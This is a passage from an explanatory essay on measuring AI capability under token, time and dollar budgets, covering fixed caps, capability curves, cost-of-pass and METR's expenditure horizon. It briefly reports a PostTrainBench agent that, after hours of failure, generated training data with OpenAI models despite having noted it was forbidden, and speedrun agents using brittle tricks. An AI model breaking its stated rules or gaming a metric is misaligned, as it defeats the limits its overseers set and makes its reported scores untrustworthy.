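Their experiments with reasoning effort were just as mixed. A higher effort setting raised GPT-5.3 Codex's score from 13.8% to 17.8% but used 2.8 times as many tokens. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 17.2% at high effort and 19.7% at medium. Rank and colleagues suspect that the extra tokens forced the model to compact its history more often, although repeated runs varied enough that the drop could be due to chance. More labor would probably raise some PostTrainBench scores and leave others unchanged.

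Newer models have done better without extra time. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scores 32.9% under the same 10-hour limit, which closes about a third of the gap between Opus 4.6 and the official versions.

Becker and the co-author also discuss WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. A model writes a program for each problem and has five iterations to debug and improve it, with limited computing resources and time. The benchmark's author estimates that a person would need a few hours per task, which amounts to hundreds of dollars of labor, while the model runs cost at most a few dollars. Becker and the co-author predicted that recent models would do much better with a budget close to the cost of human labor, and might even saturate the benchmark.

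An agentic version of WeirdML offers a partial test. GPT-5.5 averaged 88.3% at $5.30 per task, about twice its cost on the regular version, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 87.9% at $9, about five times its regular cost. Both scores were well above the models' regular results and close to 92.3%, the average of the best scores any model had achieved on each task.

The result moves in the predicted direction, but the agentic version changes how the models work as well as how much they spend, so the extra spending may not explain the gain. The budgets were also still far below the cost of having a person do the tasks, and that cost is itself a guess. *WeirdML Time Horizons* tries to rate the tasks by how long they would take a person, but it relies on language models to estimate those times.

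### When the model stops by itself

WeirdML limits models to five iterations, whereas an agent that ends its PostTrainBench run after three of the 10 allowed hours stops on its own. Both can lower a score, but they need different remedies and support different conclusions about ability.

In one PostTrainBench run, the evaluator's time limit restricted how much data Claude Opus 4.5 could use to train a model to write code. The agent began with about 203,000 examples, but the job timed out after nearly six hours, when it was 38% done and had nine hours to go. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and scored 28.7%, and raised the score to 37.3% by training on 30,000 examples in its last 48 minutes. It might have done better with more time, and the evaluator could find out how much better by raising the limit.

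Raising the time limit does little for an agent that stops early. When Rank and colleagues gave agents 20 hours, the agents often stopped well before the tenth hour, and the researchers abandoned the experiment. If scores stay flat as the time limit rises, the agent may simply have stopped working, which an evaluator could easily mistake for a plateau in ability.

Stopping early might still reflect a lack of ability. Much professional work depends on noticing that a job isn't finished, and an agent that submits a broken program because it looks fine has failed at part of the task. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and classed 16 as premature abandonment, a category that includes submitting a solution without checking it. An employer who wants to leave the agent alone with a project would count these as failures.

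Tijmstra and Bolsinova take the opposite view for human power tests. They argue that a person who uses less time than they need hasn't followed the instructions, and that the score underestimates their ability just as it would if they weren't motivated. METR took a similar view of its human participants. It paid them for up to eight hours per task, but their time horizon, measured in the same way as the models', was only about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues considered this artificially low because the payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on. They based task lengths on successful attempts only, partly to exclude people who had quit. A model that quits is still scored as a failure, so the time horizon compares people who persisted with models that may not have.

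The evaluator can test which explanation is right by changing the scaffold so that it rejects early submissions and prompts the agent to check its work and continue. If the score rises, the agent had the ability and wasn't using it. If the score stays flat, stopping early wasn't lowering it, at least in that scaffold. The higher score is the relevant one for a safety evaluation, since an attacker could make the same change in minutes.

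Agents pushed to keep working can also succeed by breaking the rules. Early in one long PostTrainBench run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models. After hours of failed attempts it did so, probably because the rule was no longer in its context. Evaluators who push agents to keep going have to check how they got their final scores.

### Where the spending should stop

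"Ample" resources have no obvious upper limit. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues raised this objection to accuracy-only benchmarks in *AI Agents That Matter*, which first appeared in 2024. In a passage that METR quotes, they cite AlphaCode, a programming system whose accuracy rose from near zero on one attempt to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Retries work especially well when the answers can be checked. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that there was "seemingly no limit" to the compute that could increase accuracy. An evaluator trying to measure a model's maximum accuracy might therefore never reach a point where adding compute stops helping.

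The usual reply is to raise the budget until the score plateaus. METR accepts this as a practical rule but notes that the result isn't well defined if the curve never flattens. Even a curve that keeps rising can look flat. Suppose a score gains two points each time the budget doubles. An evaluator who stops when another million tokens would add less than a tenth of a point will stop at just under 30 million tokens, although a budget a thousand times larger would add about 20 points. The rule works well when the curve bends sharply, but otherwise the measured ceiling depends on how small a gain the evaluator is willing to ignore.

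Another objection is that a ceiling nobody can afford to reach may not matter. If a model needs $10 million to fix a bug that an engineer would fix for $500, a software company has no reason to care that the model can fix it. The alternative in Becker and the co-author's definition addresses this by limiting spending to what a human would cost for the same task. METR (2026) has developed a related measure, the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI. METR's example is a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which a further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor.

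Human cost is a sensible cap on a model's budget for deciding whether to hire a person or pay for a model, but a poor one for many safety questions. An attacker may be unable to find a skilled accomplice at any price, or may value a successful attack at far more than an expert's wages. Some tasks have no human price because no person can do them. And performance that is too expensive today may become affordable, since the cost of a fixed level of capability has been falling quickly.

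The two stopping rules can also give different scores. At the wage Kwa and colleagues use, an eight-hour task costs about $1,150 in human labor. If a model's performance levels off at $100 of spending, both rules give the same score. If it is still improving at $1,150, the human-cost rule ends the test there, and the score may be well below what the model could achieve with more spending.

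## View two: capability is what a model can do within a stated budget

An air traffic controller who takes ten minutes to work out the right instruction has failed at the job. For work like this, the time allowed is part of the ability, so an examiner who removed the limit would be testing something else. Tijmstra and Bolsinova apply the same idea to exams in general with their concept of target ability, which is the ability a person shows at the pace a test prescribes.

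On this view, a model that completes The Last Ones with 30 million tokens but fails with 10 million can do the task at the larger budget but not at the smaller one. There is no further fact about whether it can "really" do it. Evaluators should choose a budget, state it and use it for every model.

The most obvious reason to state a budget is to make scores comparable. If one developer tests its model with a million tokens per task and another allows 50 million, the gap between their scores could come from the models or from the budgets. A fixed budget can also match the way people will use a model. A company willing to pay $2 to fix a bug needs to know what the model can do for $2. Finally, a fixed budget takes efficiency into account. Under view one, a model that needs a thousand attempts to find an answer gets the same score as one that finds it immediately.

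### AISI's 2.5-million-token cap

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks progress by giving every model the same budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. The tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting security weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on over a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI includes the budget when it states a result. For example, it reports that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

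AISI kept the cap partly so that results stay comparable over time. It also needed models to fail some tasks so that it could estimate their time horizons. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and if a model passes nearly everything, the data show only that its time horizon is beyond the longest tasks. AISI reports that without the cap, success rates are so high that "time horizons become impossible to calculate".

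This second reason is awkward for the fixed-budget view, because the cap restores failures but changes what they mean. When every test-taker could solve every item, only speed separates them, and a power test becomes something close to a speed test. Differences between the strongest models under the cap may therefore reflect how efficiently they use tokens, although AISI still reports the result as a task length. AISI says the cap understates what the models can do. It calls 2.5 million tokens relatively low and notes that it allows up to 100 million on its cyber ranges.

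Models also now fail too rarely under the cap. Six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt within the cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. AISI could make models fail more often by cutting the cap to a million tokens, but the test would then depend even more on speed, and the new results wouldn't be comparable with the old ones.

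Harder tasks are a better remedy, though they too can quickly become too easy to distinguish between models. AISI has since built tougher cyber ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the hardest, a simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, so the range distinguishes them from GPT-5.6 Sol but not from each other.

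The main reason for a cap as low as 2.5 million tokens is comparability, not cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, explains that limits keep tests affordable and comparable, but only make sense if extra budget would barely change the result. That was roughly true of older models, which soon got stuck. Models released since November 2025 can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical. Even with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing becomes expensive because many tasks are each repeated many times.

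### How leaderboards treat budgets

In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model took ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), it scored 76% at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task, a gain of 12 percentage points for a hundred times the cost. Neither figure is the single correct score for the model.

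ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, now treats cost as part of the result. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which covers a newer version made of interactive games, plots each score against the cost per task, with a line connecting one model's results at different reasoning levels. It describes intelligence as including the ability to solve problems "efficiently with minimal resources". This makes efficiency part of the ability itself, which goes further than asking evaluators to declare a budget.

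Under ARC Prize's current rules, a run of the whole evaluation may cost at most $10,000. A single puzzle at o3's high setting would have cost twice that. ARC Prize uses only one run, and publishes a configuration file for each model with its reasoning levels and token limits. If a model doesn't finish, the remaining tasks count as wrong. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize may report two results, one from a minimal scaffold that is the same for every provider and one that uses the provider's own tools for managing long conversations.

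The prize competition has much tighter limits. ARC Prize set the 2025 grand prize at 85% accuracy for about $2.50 per task, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry reached 24% at $0.20. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets the same 85% target for 2026, within the computing limits of Kaggle, which hosts the contest. A system that needed $200 per puzzle to reach that score would win nothing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* is looser. It shows cost beside the score, but ARC Prize doesn't normally check the results. It lists a system called Tycho at 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public demo for $2,986.

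One weakness of these rules is that ARC Prize calculates cost from retail prices, so a developer can make its model look more efficient by charging less for it.

Other leaderboards limit time or turns. Terminal-Bench doesn't let entrants change its time limits. The original SWE-Bench Pro paper allowed 50 turns and $2 per task, while Scale AI's leaderboard for the benchmark has used limits from 50 to 250 turns. Two SWE-Bench Pro scores may therefore have been obtained under quite different limits.

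### What "max" effort does and doesn't fix

Many published scores come with a reasoning-effort setting, such as "high" or "max", instead of a budget. This setting applies to each step separately and doesn't limit how many actions the model takes, how much text it reads, how long it runs or how many attempts it gets.

For agents, the same per-call limit can allow very different totals. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, so a run of 10 calls could use up to 160,000 reasoning tokens and a run of 500 calls up to 8 million. "Max" effort is therefore at most a maximum for each step, and a model at that setting can still fail because the evaluator stopped it after 50 turns.

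The labels also aren't comparable between companies. McFadyen and colleagues ran Anthropic's models at "xhigh" and OpenAI's at "high", and the two settings may not produce the same amount of thinking. The amount also varies between tasks at a single setting, because the model controls how much of its allowance it uses. Reports should still include the label, since it is useful to customers who can choose the same setting, but it can't replace a limit on the whole run.

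Sources often report no such limit. McFadyen and colleagues checked model announcements, leaderboards and papers, and found that 69% gave no token budget and 93% (57 of 61) gave no cost cap. The total is slightly uncertain because the table's description gives both 60 and 61 as the number of sources, and the table has 60 rows. With a total of 60, the shares are 70% and 95%. Each row pairs a source with a benchmark, so an announcement that covers two benchmarks counts twice.

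A test with a declared time limit may not need a cost cap, so these percentages don't mean that nearly every score lacks a budget. But 36 of the 60 rows give no limit on tokens, turns, time or money. For SWE-Bench Pro, 17 of 20 rows give none. Some of the developers who gave no limit may have followed the benchmark's default rules without saying so, but readers can't tell.

### Should the model know its budget?

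Students know how long an exam lasts. If an invigilator collected the papers from a three-hour exam after one hour, without warning, the marks would be a poor measure of how well the class could have done in an hour, because some students would have spent the first half hour planning an essay they expected to have three hours to finish.

AI evaluators sometimes read the scores for smaller budgets off one long run. Such a score measures how far the model gets by that point in a longer run, whereas the fixed-budget view defines capability as how well the model does when it has only that much to use. The two can differ because the best approach may depend on the budget. In the long run, the model may have used its first two million tokens to explore a network, when with a limit of 2.5 million it would have done better to try the most likely weakness at once.

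Recent experiments suggest that the difference is real. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave web-search agents separate budgets for running searches and for opening pages. Some agents also saw a running count of what they had used and what was left. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, the results were:

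| Agent | Budget for each tool | Accuracy | Average searches used | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told its budget | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ |
| Not told its budget | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0¢ |
| Not told its budget | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ |
| Told its budget | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ |

The uninformed agent with 100 searches used about 14 of them. It tended to stop because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck, without knowing how many searches remained. The informed agent did as well with a tenth of the budget. Across three models and three benchmarks, information about the budget raised accuracy by between 1 and 2.6 percentage points at the same limit. The agents also received some advice on how to use their tools at different budget levels, so the information alone may not account for all of these modest gains.

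Telling a model its budget helps only if the model can plan around it. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recording runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in four environments. It then showed each model the beginning of its own run and asked it to estimate a range for the resources it still needed, or to declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated what they needed more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still judged success feasible more than 70% of the time with 60% of the budget used. Completing more tasks correlated only weakly with making better estimates (about 0.35).

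The estimates were still useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping a run whenever the model labeled its task impossible would save 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but would also lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Models can also learn to budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) told two small Qwen3.5 models their total and remaining budget on every turn. Without further training, the models struggled to finish within budget. Training that penalised going over budget made them much more successful at this, even with limits they had not seen in training. Models that received the same budget information but were rewarded only for completing the task improved less, so for small models at least, knowing the budget does not ensure using it well.

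Lamb and colleagues also compared training methods that stop a run at the limit with methods that let it continue but reduce its reward. A run that continues past the limit can still show the model how to solve the task, which matters most when successes within the budget are rare. An evaluator could do something similar by telling the model its limit, letting it overrun, and recording late successes separately. These would still count as failures in the official score, but readers could see whether the model lacked the skill or misjudged the budget.

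On the fixed-budget view, the model should normally know its budget. Its score will then partly reflect how well it plans, as a student's does. This would be a flaw in a test of pure problem-solving, but anyone who gives an agent a real budget needs it to plan well. If the model's users won't tell it its budget, the testers should withhold it too.

### Any number is arbitrary and goes out of date

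Nothing about cybersecurity makes 2.5 million tokens the right budget. A budget that seems generous can also look small within a year. In early 2025 the research group Epoch AI allowed 100,000 tokens per problem on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and by November it allowed a million. As prices fall, a fixed token cap becomes less realistic, and a fixed dollar cap buys more computation each year.

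AISI describes a less arbitrary way to choose the budget, which the security company Irregular proposed. The evaluator divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes, and can set the budget where this cost per success is lowest. That point lies somewhere between a very small budget, where each success is expensive because almost nothing succeeds, and a very large one, where much of the money goes to runs that were already hopeless.

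The budget with the lowest compute per success may still miss a good deal of a model's ability. Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, and a larger limit doubles the total compute but raises the number of successes to 50. Compute per success rises by 60%, so this method selects the smaller limit, even though the model solves 25% more under the larger one. The selected budget also differs between models. If each model is tested at its own budget, the scores no longer share the limit that made them comparable.

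AISI is now working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether a model still solves harder tasks when it gets more compute. This makes the budget less arbitrary because it uses the plateau from view one, but it has the same difficulty with models that keep improving with more compute. AISI has also started to test models at several budgets, partly because the choice of budget affects how fast progress appears to be.

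Defenders of a fixed budget can accept that the size of the budget is a convention. The length of an exam is also a convention, but a university still learns something about its applicants from a three-hour exam. AISI's statement about Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 16-minute tasks will remain true if tokens become ten times cheaper. It will matter less because more people will be able to afford larger budgets. But readers will know what it meant and can judge whether it still applies to them, which they can't do if a score has no stated budget.

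This is a good argument for declaring the budget and the rule for counting tokens, but a weaker one for testing at only one budget, because a clear result at 2.5 million tokens doesn't show what would happen at 50 million. A government worried about well-funded attackers needs to know what happens at the higher budget, though a company that will never spend more than the cap does not.

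## View three: capability is a curve, or a price

One graph could serve both the government and the company by showing the model's chance of success at every budget the evaluator tested. Each could then look up the budget that concerns it. On this third view, the graph is the result, and the evaluator wouldn't add a verdict on whether the model "can" do the task. For The Last Ones, the evaluator would report a success rate of zero at 10 million tokens and whatever rates the model reaches at 30 million and 100 million.

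AISI now argues for this view. Tasks that take people longer also tend to take agents more tokens, so a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. If performance is still rising at the cap, the score is only a lower bound. Noam Brown of OpenAI makes a more general argument in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Longer reasoning, scaffolds and teams of agents all raise performance by using more compute, and Brown argues that single-number benchmarks obscure how capability and safety change as a result. Brown proposes plotting performance against compute, and revising benchmarks and developers' safety frameworks to allow for realistic heavy use.

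McFadyen and colleagues point out that both ends of the curve matter for safety. The high end shows what a well-funded group could achieve, and the low end shows what people with little money could do, including those who would misuse the model.

### Defining the curve

McFadyen and colleagues build the curve from individual runs. Let $s_i$ be the final score of run $i$, which on a pass-or-fail task is 1 if any of the model's submissions was correct and 0 otherwise. Let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The curve for the run is then

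$$S_i(t) = s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so the run scores nothing until it succeeds and keeps its score from then on. The capability curve is the average over all $N$ runs:

$$S_{\text{agg}}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i(t)$$

Suppose an evaluator runs a model five times with a cap of 10 million tokens. Three runs succeed, after 1, 4 and 9 million tokens, and the other two fail. The curve is zero below 1 million tokens, then steps up to 20% at 1 million, 40% at 4 million and 60% at 9 million.

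A curve defined like this can never fall, because it counts a task as solved once the model has found a right answer, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks. The results for small budgets are also taken from the early parts of long runs, so they miss any change of plan the model would make under a tighter limit.

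Averaging also loses some information. A score of 50% could mean the model always solves half the tasks, or that it solves every task half the time. AISI therefore tracks reliability and the hardest task solved alongside the overall success rate.

### Reading a number off the curve

Most people will still want a number. In July 2026 METR published a list of the metrics that an evaluator can calculate once the curve is known. Two invented agents show how they differ:

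| Spending per task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 20% |
| $10 | 50% | 40% |
| $100 | 52% | 60% |
| $1,000 | 52% | 80% |

The usual metric is the score at a fixed budget. By this metric, A leads by 10 points at $10 but trails by 8 at $100. METR considers the metric sufficient for most purposes if scores reliably level off at a low budget. If both agents' scores leveled off by $100, as A's do, any budget from $100 up would give almost the same comparison.

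The score at the plateau is 52% for A, while B has no plateau in the range tested. To decide whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues use the slope between half the cap and the cap:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here $y$ is the score in percentage points, and $g_{\text{cap}}$ is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat anything below 1 point as weak remaining growth. Under view one, a steady gain of two points per doubling could pass for a plateau. Under this rule it never counts as flat, because the rule uses ratios of budgets and so gives a $g_{\text{cap}}$ of about 6.6 at any cap. The 1-point threshold is still a convention, and a curve whose $g_{\text{cap}}$ is below it could start rising again at a larger budget.

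An evaluator can instead fix a target score and measure the spending needed to reach it. A needs $10 to reach 50%, and B needs about $32 if its score rises evenly between $10 and $100 on a logarithmic scale. For a target of 60%, B needs $100, and no amount of money is enough for A. This metric summarizes progress well if each new model has the same curve as the last one, shifted left because every score has become cheaper by the same factor. METR doubts that progress works this way, because newer models seem to reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price.

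The last of these metrics is the return to spending, or how much the score rises as the budget grows. B gains 20 points with each tenfold increase. If the curve is straight on suitable axes, its slope and a single point describe it fully. Some scores rise by a fixed number of points for each doubling of the budget, and others by a fixed percentage, but METR warns that there may be no consistent pattern. Success rates also cannot exceed 100%, and the last few points may be worth the most, since going from 95% to 100% can matter far more than going from 40% to 45%.

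A buyer who knows what a success is worth can combine score and spending into one number. Suppose a fixed bug is worth $200 to a company, and an agent fixes it 50% of the time for $5, 70% for $20 or 75% for $60. The expected gain after costs is $95, $120 or $90, so the company should spend $20. A free agent with a 60% success rate would also be worth $120, so METR would call 60% the paid agent's expenditure-adjusted score. This score applies only to a company that values a fix at $200. If a fix were worth $2,000, the $60 option would be the best.

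### What a solution costs

Suppose one model costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time, while another costs $9 and succeeds 60% of the time. The first needs ten attempts on average, so a correct solution costs $20. The second needs fewer than two and costs $15 per solution, although each attempt is more than four times as expensive. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define this price for a model $m$ and a problem $p$ as

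$$v(m,p) = \frac{C_m(p)}{R_m(p)}$$

where $C_m(p)$ is the expected cost of an attempt and $R_m(p)$ is the chance that it succeeds. If the model never succeeds, the cost-of-pass is infinite. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and it has to be applied to one problem at a time. A model that always solves one problem in ten and never solves the other nine also has an average success rate of 10%, but retrying won't help it. Its cost-of-pass is $2 on the one problem and infinite on the rest, and $20 isn't the right price for any of them.

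Erol and colleagues then take the cheapest option for each problem from among the models and a human expert, who they assume is nearly always right. If the expert charged $18, a buyer would choose the $15 model over the expert and the $20 model, but would hire the expert for problems neither model could solve.

The experiments covered ten models released up to early 2025, so the prices are out of date, but the results show why cost per attempt and accuracy are both poor guides on their own. On two-digit addition, where every model did well, o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as the small Llama 3.1 8B. On problems from AIME 2024, a maths competition, the average cost with a human as the fallback was $2.85 with o1 and $15.33 with the Llama model. Taking a majority vote over three or four answers didn't lower the cost on any of the six datasets, which is unsurprising because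 three answers cost three times as much and the success rate would have to triple to make up for it.

Cost-of-pass leaves out the cost of checking which attempts succeed. If checking each answer costs $3, the price per solution in the first example rises from $20 to $50 for the cheap model and from $15 to $20 for the expensive one. Software tests can make checking almost free, but a lawyer usually has to read legal advice. METR mentions that GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable work, does count the time and cost of expert review and of redoing bad work.

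Comparing costs with human wages also helps to interpret rising costs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why models now cost more to run. They may be completing larger tasks, which would also cost more for a person to do, or they may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. If an agent's runs go from $1 to $100 as its tasks grow from one hour of human work to a hundred, its cost relative to human labor stays the same. If the tasks had stayed the same size, that relative cost would have risen a hundredfold.

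### Where people overtake agents

On METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, agents did better than human experts on small budgets and worse on large ones.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on longer tasks. AI agents and people who had or were working towards machine learning PhDs tried to reproduce the results of recent research papers, writing all the code from scratch. OpenAI's o1 was ahead at first, but its score mostly levelled off after an hour, and people overtook it after 24 hours. On three of the papers, people scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The comparison favoured the people in some ways, because three of them attempted each paper, only the best continued after the first week, and they could use AI assistants.

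Measuring money instead of time would barely have changed where o1 fell behind people. A 12-hour run cost about $400, which would pay for less than three hours of human work at the wage Kwa and colleagues used. But o1's score was nearly flat, so the crossover depended on how long people took to reach that score, and 24 hours of their work would cost roughly $3,450.

Even if an agent beats a person when each has $1,000, running it twice might not beat a person with $2,000. METR explains why with what it calls an apple-picking model. Agents can reach only some kinds of improvement, like a picker who can reach only the lower branches. The first run takes most of the apples there, leaving few for the second, while a person can keep climbing.

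The point where the curves cross is METR's expenditure horizon. If $s_A(x)$ and $s_H(x)$ are the scores that an agent and a person reach by spending $x$ dollars, the horizon is

$$\sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

The horizon is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as the person. Using the agent at that budget saves nothing, because a person would achieve the same result for the same money, so it isn't the budget a buyer should choose. METR defines the saving separately, as the largest gap between what a person would need to spend to match the agent's result and what the agent spent.

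### The NanoGPT study

METR tried the metric on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public training contest that fixes the hardware (eight graphics processors) and the standard the model must reach. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To draw the human curve, METR estimated what progress costs. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records, worth a combined 9.8%, had taken 142 hours, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from the code and the discussion around it, then scaled the estimates up because they were too low for the six records with known hours. Together, these methods gave about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. The cost per 1% seems to have stayed about the same while the training time fell from three minutes to a minute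 and a half.

Six models then worked alone, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds of training time. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including on experiments. Training times vary by chance, so METR re-ran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so their horizons were $0, while the other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 managed about 1%. METR estimates the total human effort on the contest at about $250,000, so it concludes that agents working alone had made little difference.

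The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR says the ranking is roughly preserved, but it reverses in the first row. The $14,400 figure is also above the $10,000 limit for a run, so it seems to depend on the assumption that the agent's final result would hold at higher spending. The true human cost could well be higher than $2,500, since the estimate leaves out most of the time contributors spent thinking and discussing ideas, as well as the research papers they drew on.

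The agents' results have other caveats. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, whereas the human figure covers only labor. METR suspects its set-up was wasteful but doesn't expect cheaper experiments to change the horizons much. The starting record already included some AI-written improvements, which may have used up gains that were easy for agents. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from brittle tricks, such as stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target.

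The study also did not include the newest models available. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 are missing. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* includes all three in a related contest to improve the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. By its figures, after 24 hours Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, compared with about 16% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5. After 8.7 days, Fable 5 had closed 81.7%.

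METR wrote in July 2026 that agents still did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. Fable 5's result fits that description, since the model hadn't matched the human record. But the budget at which people overtake agents has probably risen. Prime Intellect's leaderboard can't show by how much, because it measures the agents' time and has no curve for human spending.

These contests don't measure what people and agents achieve together, though much research is now done that way. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to speed up a training script, with either Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The comparison holds the score fixed and measures how many human hours each person-and-AI team needs to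 reach it. Everyone had an AI model, so the pilot doesn't show how either group would have compared with people working without one.

### Three objections

Curves are expensive to measure, mostly because runs with large budgets are expensive. For a pass-or-fail task, the curve costs no more than a single test at its highest budget, because the same runs supply the scores for smaller budgets. But a higher budget per run leaves money for fewer tasks or fewer repeats. Starace and colleagues estimated that running o1 once on all 20 papers, for 12 hours each, would cost $8,000 before grading. If costs rise evenly with time, the same money would buy 80 three-hour runs, which would give a more precise score at a less interesting budget. Tasks with scores that improve gradually cost more, because somebody also has to verify the intermediate results, as METR did with its repeated NanoGPT runs.

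Even with the extra money, an evaluator gets a curve that depends on the scaffold as well as the model. On RE-Bench, Becker and a co-author found that scores rose steadily when they took the best of more and more runs, while a single run usually levelled off. An evaluator could therefore draw a flat curve or a rising one for the same model. The meaning of a budget can also vary. METR points out that giving every task $10 isn't the same as giving a hundred tasks $1,000 to share, because the agent could save money on the easy tasks and spend it on the hard ones.

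A more practical complaint is that a curve doesn't settle yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a company should release a model. Defenders of the curve can reply that whoever makes the decision should choose the budget, since the evaluator may not know what a customer can afford or an attacker would pay. Two people can then read different answers from the same curve without disagreeing about the model. The reply seems right, but it concedes something to the fixed-budget view, because each decision still depends on the score at one or two budgets. The advantage of the curve is that the evaluator doesn't have to guess those budgets in advance.

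Prices based on human work, by contrast, may soon stop working. If an agent beats people at every budget, the curves never cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value. Even before then, if the two curves rise at nearly the same rate, a small measurement error can move the crossing a long way. More generally, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) already report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

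Evaluators could still compare agents with people for a while by what each costs to reach the same score. If a person needs $1,000 and an agent needs $50, the agent is 20 times cheaper, and this ratio can keep rising after people have fallen behind at every budget. The ratio may depend on the target score, so the evaluator has to state the target, and it must be a score that people can reach at some price. For higher scores, evaluators can still compare models with each other, for example by how many dollars each needs for a further 1% gain.

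## Does performance level off as the budget grows?

The first view reports a model's performance ceiling, which exists only if performance levels off as the budget grows. Testing at a fixed budget is harmless only if that budget is large enough to reach the plateau. In experiments, performance has leveled off in some cases and kept rising in others, sometimes for the same model on different tasks.

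### Seven benchmarks at larger budgets

The widest comparison comes from McFadyen and colleagues. Their main experiment gave six models the same scaffold and, on most benchmarks, far more tokens than published tests usually allow. The models were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The benchmarks were Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath, the hard subset of HealthBench, and the non-multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test covering many academic subjects.

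Each model ran ten times on every task. In five of those runs it received oracle feedback, meaning that after each submission the scaffold reported whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In the other five, the scaffold reported only that the answer had been saved. The model could keep submitting new answers in all ten runs.

The researchers compared the score at their cap with the score at a typical published budget. Where published budgets varied, they used the top of the range. The last column below shows the average gain in score per tenfold increase in budget.

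| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
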